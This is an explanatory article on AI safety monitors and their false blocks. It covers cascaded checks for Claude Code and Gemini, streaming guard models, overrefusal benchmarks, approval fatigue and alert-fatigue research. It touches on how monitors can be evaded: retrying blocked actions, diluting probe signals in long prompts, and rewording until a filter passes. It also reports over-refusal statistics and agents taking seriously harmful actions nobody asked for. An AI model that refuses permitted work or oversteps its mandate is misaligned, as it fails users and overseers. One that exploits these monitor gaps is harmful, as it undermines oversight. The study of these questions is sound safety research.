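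The value of the second pass depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second pass would prevent about 810 false blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile unless the extra miss does more harm than roughly 800 false blocks. Damaging a company's live database could do that much harm, but deleting a disposable test file would not. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

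#### Why a false block costs one retry

Anthropic limits the disruption from false blocks with a rule it calls *deny-and-continue*. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the restriction, then continues working. A false block usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. If every block ended the session instead, even a 0.4% false-block rate could cut many long sessions short.

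Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because repeated attempts resemble one another. The risk is still a reason for Anthropic's limits on repeated blocks. If an agent reaches a limit with no user present, the program stops.

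### Other ways to build the fast check

#### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check whether requests to Google's Gemini models seek help with cyberattacks. In its two-threshold cascade, requests with low probe scores go through, those with very high scores are immediately classed as harmful, and a language model checks only those in between. This saves time on obvious cases, but the language model can't correct the probe when it gives a harmless request a very high score or a harmful one a low score.

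When the second monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade sent it about 8% of requests. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone, by the researchers' weighted measure, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap for most of the settings they compared, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper reports costs but not delays in milliseconds.

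The probe and the language model, Flash, had different weaknesses. Used alone, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, while Flash flagged 0.3%. The probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and Flash flagged 14.1%. Both missed 8.6% of short harmful requests.

To choose thresholds, the researchers gave the false-block rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates, a single miss can still count for more than a single false block. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a one-point rise in the false-block rate affects about 100,000 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate, so the tenfold weight treats a single miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a single false block.

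The way probes combine their token scores can make them inaccurate on long prompts. One test used prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. A probe that averaged its score over every token missed 99% of the harmful requests, because the surrounding code diluted the signal. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens, missed none of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts, because a very long text has many chances to produce a stray high score.

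The selected probe averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. Like Anthropic's 16-token average, it detects several suspicious tokens close together.

#### Streaming guard models

Streaming monitors that run as separate models, often called guard models, don't need access to the chatbot's activations, so they can check the output of another company's model. The comparison tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) use the usual rule for such monitors, which counts a response as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point. This rule makes false blocks more likely in longer responses. If each token had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5% of harmless 500-token responses would trigger one.

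The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard model that reduces false alarms by flagging a response only after two unsafe tokens in a row. This model scored about two points lower on F1 than the version that reads complete responses.

The Qwen Team measured delay in tokens. For ordinary responses, in nearly 86% of cases the first flag fell within the sentence that human reviewers had marked as the start of the harm. When the response included the model's written reasoning, the monitor detected harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens per second, writing 128 tokens takes about 2.6 seconds, long enough for a reader to see several sentences.

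Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for material that one operator might allow and another might block, and each operator can choose whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. Treating it as safe raised the F1 score of the largest complete-text version from 68.8 to 81.3 on a set of test prompts with permissive rules, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on a set with strict rules. Extra computing time would not remove false blocks caused by these policy differences.

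Monitors need training on unfinished text to judge it well. In *SentGuard*'s tests, the complete-response version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of harmless responses at some point when it judged them sentence by sentence, while the streaming version flagged 13%. But the streaming version also caught fewer harmful responses within two sentences (37% against 52%), so part of its lower false-alarm rate may come from being more lenient.

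This training usually requires labels that show where in a response the harm begins, which take a lot of work to produce. The Qwen Team produced them by having several models continue each unfinished response. It marked a token as unsafe only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that point unsafe on its own. *Kelp* (2025) describes a streaming monitor that needs only one label per response and had higher F1 scores than Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most of the datasets compared. Simpler labels could make it easier to collect more of the harmless borderline cases that cause false blocks.

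#### OpenAI's topic filter

The first stage of a cascade can also check for something easier to detect than danger. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a two-tier monitor whose first tier checks only whether content is related to biology. The second, more expensive tier runs only on content the first one flags. A student's question about cell division will always trigger the first tier, but this only leads to a second check. In the quoted description, OpenAI calls the first tier fast but doesn't give a time.

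The savings from this design depend on what users talk about. A general chatbot might escalate a small share of its conversations, but a tutoring service for biology students would escalate nearly all of them and save almost nothing.

#### Reusing the model's stored computation

An external monitor has to process the whole conversation, so its delay grows with the length of the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reusing results the chatbot has already stored. At regular intervals, the system makes a temporary copy of the unfinished response and adds the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn. A probe then reads the chatbot's activations at that marker. Harmful and harmless responses were much easier to tell apart from these activations than from those at the last word the chatbot had written.

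Each check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the response's length, while an external monitor took nearly 500 milliseconds on a response of 10,000 tokens. In one set of experiments, the researchers checked every 25 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes 25 tokens in half a second, so pausing for each check would slow the response by about 5%.

The probe also produced few false blocks. With a version of Google's Gemma 2 model, it flagged 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. Asking the same model in words whether its response was harmful led to false blocks on 20.6%. The probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide. A few harmful words may also reach the reader between checks.

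### What a check gains when it need not block

Asking the model in words is more useful when its answer isn't used to block a response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude review each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. The review reuses stored computation, so it adds little more, less than 2% according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

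Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger monitor had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other monitor, which can be wrong. An inline check with a 1% false-positive rate would block about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. That rate is 20 times the 0.05% flag rate of Constitutional Classifiers++. Self-assessment doesn't block conversations, so a false flag affects the user only if it leads to action against the account.

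A later review can also combine evidence from many conversations. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups flags by customer every day and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. Suppose an account with three flags in a day receives a human review. If false flags were independent, a harmless customer with 20 conversations would have about a one in 1,000 chance of review, while a customer with five harmful conversations among the 20 would have about a 93% chance. But false flags may not be independent for some people, such as security researchers, whose ordinary work may set off the monitor repeatedly, so the rule could treat them unfairly.

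When Anthropic tested self-assessment as an inline check, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to the same article. Unlike a silent flag, a block shows attackers that their wording failed, so they can try again until something works.

A cascade can also search for extremely rare events when it doesn't have to meet a latency budget. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity for cases in which a model had broken into outside computer systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million records, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these and found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The scan escalated more than two million records for each incident, which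 would be far too many if each escalation kept a user waiting.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that gets the model to help with something harmful may also distort its self-assessment of the same conversation. A small external monitor is worse at interpreting the conversation, but the prompt has not already influenced it. O'Shei expects operators to keep both kinds of check, and Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer.

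## How false blocks are counted and what they cost

Published error rates for monitors often measure different things. The abstract of Cunningham and colleagues' paper calls the production monitor's 0.05% flag rate a "refusal rate", although it includes correct blocks. A flag rate is close to the false-block rate when harmful requests are very rare, but one attacker can quickly raise the flag rate by sending thousands of harmful requests, without affecting any harmless user.

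### How one system can report both 0.05% and 5%

Suppose a coding agent runs 10,000 sessions in a day, and a monitor checks 100 harmless actions in each. The monitor wrongly blocks 500 of these million actions, each in a different session. It has then falsely blocked 0.05% of actions and interrupted 5% of sessions, so an operator and a critic can report different rates that are both accurate. If the sessions belong to 1,000 programmers and no one has more than one action falsely blocked, half of the programmers are affected that day.

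The operator could make the rate look even lower by counting actions that skip the monitor, such as edits inside the project. If the agent also takes nine million of these, the rate falls to 0.005%. A rate per checked action is useful for comparing two versions of a monitor, but a rate per session or per user is closer to what people experience.

### What each method of counting misses

A shadow deployment blocks nobody, so the operator can't see whether users would have rephrased, given up or complained. It may also underestimate the false-block rate, because in live use a blocked user often sends a similar request and is blocked again.

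*WildReward* (2026) uses a language model to read chat logs and sort refusals into justified and false ones. The model's instructions define a refusal as justified if the request is harmful or sensitive, and their examples include self-harm and sexual content. The model could therefore classify a refusal as justified when a worried parent asks about the warning signs of self-harm.

Even recognising a refusal is difficult. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared a search for stock refusal phrases with the verdicts of two AI judges. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the refusal rate was 32.8% by the search and 20.9% by the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the search found too few refusals, 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%. Such errors matter even more in ordinary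 traffic. If the true refusal rate is 0.05% and a judge mistakes 1% of normal answers for refusals, it will report about 20 times the true rate.

The result also depends on which interface the researcher tests. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT and found that the chatbots' websites moderated them more strictly than the programming interfaces researchers usually use.

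Complaints and appeals come only from people who notice a block and think it is worth contesting. People who get an answer from a weaker fallback model may not notice the block, and others switch to another product without complaining. An operator who counts only complaints could therefore mistake a drop caused by users leaving for an improvement.

### What overrefusal benchmarks measure

Many researchers avoid having to label real traffic by writing prompts they know to be harmless. *Overrefusal* is the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game.

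XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early test of this kind. It has 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words in safe contexts, and 200 harmful prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts. It used language models to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then used other models to filter out any that remained harmful. It also includes a smaller, harder set that the leading models of the time often refused.

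XSTest is now so easy that many chatbots get nearly the same score. In August 2026 Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public test sets. Each model wrote refusals to between one and seven of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Newer tests still show differences between the models, which refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject.

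Jordan also recorded which layer stopped each request. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of prompts, the lowest rate of the six. But Anthropic's separate filter blocked another 17.4%, which gave Opus 5 the third-highest rate overall. Counting only the refusals the model wrote would have missed about three-quarters of the total.

Several layers together stop more harmless requests than any one of them alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever layer is responsible. An unprotected chatbot refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. The share was 26% with a guard model added, and 39% with an instruction that primed the chatbot to refuse. In a set of six safeguards that did not include the guard model, at least one led to a refusal on 56% of the prompts.

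#### Why the results do not carry over to ordinary traffic

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, compares monitors on benchmark prompts and on more ordinary requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Some WildChat requests may be harmful, so the WildChat figures are best read as flag rates rather than false-block rates.

| Monitor | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
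|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| Qwen3Guard, complete-text version | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |

Of the monitors *PGuard* compares, WildGuard blocked the fewest harmless prompts on XSTest, and YuFeng-XGuard blocked the fewest on OR-Bench. GradSafe did poorly on XSTest but blocked the smallest share of both Alpaca and WildChat requests, so an operator who chose a monitor by its XSTest score would have rejected the one that interfered least with ordinary use.

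Other comparisons show the same inconsistency. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, found that Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. But in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on harmless prompts containing phrases typical of attempts to hijack a model. This second test mainly measures sensitivity to particular phrases. A monitor called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such phrase and 10.6% of those with three.

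A benchmark also cannot show how common its prompts are in real use. Let s be the share of harmless traffic that resembles the benchmark, b the block rate on those requests, and o the block rate on everything else. The false-block rate is then

s × b + (1 − s) × o.

If one harmless request in 1,000 resembles the hard OR-Bench prompts, and a monitor blocks 17.4% of those and 0.01% of the rest, its overall false-block rate is about 0.027%, roughly one six-hundredth of the benchmark result. For a security researcher, half of whose harmless requests resemble those prompts, the rate is 8.7%. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for finding what a monitor misjudges than for estimating how often it does so in practice.

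### What a false block costs the user

#### Dissatisfaction and lost trust

Users strongly prefer answers over refusals when they can see both. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models the same question and choose the better response. Normal responses won 36% of their comparisons, and refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8%. Refusals for technical reasons, such as a lack of current data, won 16%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against normal responses.

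Many of these refusals may have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users preferred refusals somewhat more often when the tool had flagged the prompt, but still in only 11% of those comparisons.

The figures probably overstate dissatisfaction in an ordinary chat, where users don't see a second model's answer. They also cover refusals written by the model, and a monitor's fixed message might do worse, since longer refusals and those closer to the user's topic won more often.

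*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested different ways of wording refusals and found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. A monitor that stops the whole response prevents the model from giving partial help, such as a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

Explaining a refusal helps less when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate 18 responses each from 1 to 5. When two of the 18 were refusals, a short explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate.

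The experiment found little sign that refusals damage trust in a system's other answers. People rated those answers as equally accurate and satisfying whether or not the system also refused some questions. But the system attributed its refusals to missing or conflicting information. A safety block may offend people more because it can imply that they meant harm.

#### Leaving the conversation or the product

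Researchers can use chat logs to detect some of the people who leave without complaining. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this randomness as a natural experiment to compare how often users send another message after a refusal and after an answer, while adjusting for the request's content and apparent risk.

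In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These estimates are adjusted because people who send risky requests are often less likely to continue whatever the response. For a model called Koala, the adjustment reduced the difference from 21 points to about 3.

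Users who send another message after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request. Leaving isn't a reliable sign of dissatisfaction either, since someone who gets a good answer may also stop there. The study covers older models and requests with at least a slight sign of risk, and it doesn't separate false refusals from justified ones. It follows users only to the end of the conversation, so it doesn't measure how many abandoned the product.

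Some people who leave get worse answers elsewhere. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) model how people choose between chatbots and find that strict moderation by companies with better, proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. A user who switches because of a harmless but suspicious-looking question then loses the difference in quality between the two answers. Fallback causes a similar loss, but the user stays with the same company, and a count of refusals may miss it.

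#### Lost work and help that comes too late

How much extra work a false block creates for a user depends partly on whether sending the same prompt again works. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused, sent each one four more times, and found that the model usually refused again. A user may therefore have to reword the request, add context or look elsewhere.

Delay is most serious in an emergency. A nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is dangerous, or an engineer may need to understand an attack still under way. The same false block could delay either of them by a few seconds or cause real harm, depending on whether they have another source at hand. The operator's logs record the block but not what happened to the patient or the network, so the effects of these delays are largely unmeasured.

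An attacker can also deliberately cause false blocks by putting text that triggers a monitor into material that other people's AI systems will read.

### Who bears the cost

False blocks are hardest on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. For example, the probe Google selected for Gemini wrongly flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary requests. If security staff were a small part of a company's user base, the company-wide average would barely show this difference.

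Scientists and clinicians face a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged only 1.3% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, but 7.6% of GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 13.2% of MMLU (exam questions in subjects that include medicine and biology). They don't break the results down by subject, so the figures don't show how often a doctor or biologist would be blocked. The results do show that a monitor can handle alarming words well and still misjudge technical questions.

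Monitors can also work less well in some languages. In *PGuard*'s tests, WildGuard's prompt F1 score was 0.869 on a general safety test but 0.726 and 0.589 on two multilingual ones. Both false blocks and missed harmful prompts can lower F1, so speakers of the affected languages might get more false blocks, less protection or both. Speakers of dialects that are rare in the training data could have the same problem.

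People who speak to an AI system may be refused more often than people who type. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input, using harmless requests that seem harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average, and all the models refused less when the researchers also described the background in text. The requests are again deliberately difficult, but the results suggest that the models make poor use of harmless context when it is only in the audio.

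The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes refusals of requests for political material. Some models gave legal, policy or safety reasons, while others refused briefly without explanation. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns that these differences may confuse users. Someone who receives no reason can't tell whether rephrasing the request would help or the topic itself is off limits.

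### The case that the cost is small

Many false blocks delay the user by only seconds. Claude Code's agent usually needs one retry, and in six of Kireyev's 13 comparisons a refusal had no clear effect on whether the user continued. Nahar and colleagues found that average satisfaction across all 18 responses fell only from 3.38 to 3.21 when two of them were explained refusals. Two in 18 is a far higher share than the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production monitor. One can therefore argue that a small, widely shared inconvenience is justified if it stops rare but severe misuse.

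This argument works for the typical block, but the total can depend on the exceptions, as an estimate using only assumed numbers shows. A chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95 of those and has a false-block rate of 0.05%, so it wrongly blocks about 5,000 requests a day. Of the users affected, 90% rephrase and continue, 9.9% find the answer elsewhere, and 0.1% suffer a serious loss equivalent to 40 hours of work. In addition, 1% of them contact support.

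| Result of the false block | Number per day | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User rephrases | 4,500 | 30 seconds | 37.5 hours |
| User finds the answer elsewhere | 495 | 20 minutes | 165 hours |
| Serious loss | 5 | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Contact with support | 50 | 15 minutes of staff time | 12.5 hours |

Users lose a total of 415 hours a day to false blocks, or about five minutes per block, although the typical user loses only 30 seconds. Five blocks out of 5,000 account for nearly half of the lost time. At $50 an hour, the false blocks cost $20,750 a day, or about $218 for each harmful request that the monitor stops. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the monitor is worthwhile if those harmful requests would have done more than $218 of damage each on average.

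The estimate leaves out users who abandon the product, and it depends heavily on the share of serious losses, which is the hardest number to measure. If that share is 1% instead of 0.1%, and the extra cases come out of the group that finds the answer elsewhere, the total rises to 2,200 hours and the break-even damage to about $1,160. An operator would therefore learn more by contacting a sample of blocked users to find the serious cases than by measuring rephrasing time more precisely.

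## What people do when a check keeps interrupting them

People adapt to a check that keeps interrupting them, sometimes in ways that reduce its protection. They may approve its prompts without reading them, switch it off, reword their own requests, or move to another tool. The best data come from coding agents, many of which ask the programmer to approve commands before they run.

### Approving without reading

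In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone can't establish this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous commands will still approve 99.9% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. The 39% suggests that they read plans, but it is weak evidence of how well they would spot a dangerous command.

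Programmers differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, users could approve 97% of prompts and still stop most of the dangerous ones.

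In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor did coding work in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic monitor, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

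| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the monitor alone.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect fatigue or differences between the testers, since each saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random, and testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

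Anthropic published these results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, and programmers are probably more careful with their own projects. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the monitor may have caught them more easily than the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, 17% of which it missed. Still, if programmers working on their own projects stopped such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop only about 41% of them, less than half the monitor's rate.

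People without a software background were more attentive in an independent experiment, though they saw far fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed.

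Reducing the number of prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. One group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They never saw prompts for actions they had forbidden, which partly explains the high approval rate. Even if those forbidden actions count as refusals, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided every time. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

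Approving without reading weakens protection but doesn't remove it, because the person still has a chance to notice something wrong. That chance depends on the person and on how clearly the prompt describes the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it can run anything hidden in the script, so even someone who reads the prompt carefully may miss the danger.

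### Switching the check off

Many programmers go further and stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half do.

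Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The 62% includes both people who once stopped the prompts for a harmless test command and people who always work without prompts. The 25% is a share of sessions, so frequent users count more. Some of those sessions may run in a sandbox or on a disposable machine, where an unchecked command can do less damage.

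Convenience seems to be a common reason people bypass checks, as it can be when factory workers bypass a machine's guards. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, 13 said they click "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. One of Salerno's interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

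*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that permanent approvals reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. *Options, Not Clicks* presents a design that can limit the damage, in which "Always Allow" covers only a specific boundary, such as particular files or other resources. In the ordinary version used for comparison, the same click gave unrestricted permission to use the tool.

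The more carefully someone reads the prompts, the more protection they lose by turning them off. A person who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands lets 86.4% through, so switching to bypass mode increases the number that run by about 16%. For a careful reader who stops 90%, the same switch would let ten times as many run. For the same reason, Anthropic concedes that replacing prompts with auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

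*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval. The reports show that skipping approval can contribute to problems, but not how often, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches from auto mode to manual approval when working on live infrastructure.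 If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more dangerous work, and some of the difference will come from the work rather than the approval method.

### What research on alarms adds

Researchers studied similar behaviour in aviation and other fields long before coding agents existed. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse and argue that designers often set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

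Software warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) explains that frequent false warnings can produce a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers disregard the alerts. The risk is greater if several kinds of alert share the same sound, because false alarms of one kind may make controllers ignore the others.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish *compliance*, the tendency to act on an alert, from *reliance*, the tendency to hold off while there is no alert. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when there is no alert. Frequent false alarms should therefore reduce compliance, while frequent misses should reduce reliance.

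Experiments partly support this. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had people fly a simulated drone with no warning aid, a perfect one, or one that was 60% reliable. The unreliable aid tended either to raise false alarms or to miss failures. In two similar experiments, pilots handled system failures worse with the aid prone to false alarms. They did worse on their other tasks with the aid prone to misses, presumably because they had to watch the instruments themselves. The two effects aren't completely separate, however, since other experiments found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

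#### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions resembles a permission prompt, because the doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides they judged appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that most of the warnings are poor.

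Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts were probably false alarms, because in 52% of all alerts the patient had already received the drug after the hospital recorded the allergy.

But doctors overrode alerts at nearly the same rate whatever the circumstances: 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of this, and 98.5% when the alert warned of a potentially life-threatening reaction. If they had been weighing each alert, these rates should have differed more. The researchers suggest that overriding may have become automatic.

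Doctors can be much more selective when alerts are specific to the patient. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the alerts warned that a patient's genes affected how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts (1,479 of 2,361). They accepted only 40% when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers before, but about 96% otherwise. Acceptance was also high in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, where doctors in Saudi Arabia accepted between 71% and 78% of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit. The hospitals in these studies differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that better alerts caused the higher acceptance.

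Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested possible causes of fatigue using records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. If that pattern holds, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The number of alerts and their repetition therefore seem to matter more than how long people have been seeing them.

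#### What carries over to AI users

The hospital findings apply most directly to permission prompts, which are even less selective than drug alerts because they appear for harmless and dangerous commands alike. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, only 0.1% of prompts concern a real danger, so the theory predicts low compliance. Ancker's results suggest that removing repeated and irrelevant prompts would help, although, given Yan's experiment, people may not read the remaining ones any more carefully.

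Users can't ignore an automatic monitor's block, so if the monitor stops too much harmless work, the cry-wolf effect is more likely to lead to disuse, where people turn it off or leave the product. If it rarely interrupts them, they may come to assume that no interruption means nothing is wrong. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them only when needed. One session ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If the monitor misses a problem in a session like that, nobody is watching to catch it.

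The same article reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 contained a block, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. The figure can't show whether the blocks were correct. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured, and assuming independent errors, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, would still have about a 10% chance of containing a block.

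### Rewording the request

When users can't approve a request themselves, many ask again. Kireyev used a language model to classify what people wrote after a chatbot refused them. In 58% of the messages that contained text, users retried or rephrased the request. In another 20%, they escalated, for example by trying to manipulate or threaten the chatbot. When the chatbot had answered, users escalated in only 6.5% of messages.

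These shares leave out people who gave up, and they concern refusals by the models themselves. People may respond differently to a monitor's fixed message, especially when their requests are clearly harmless.

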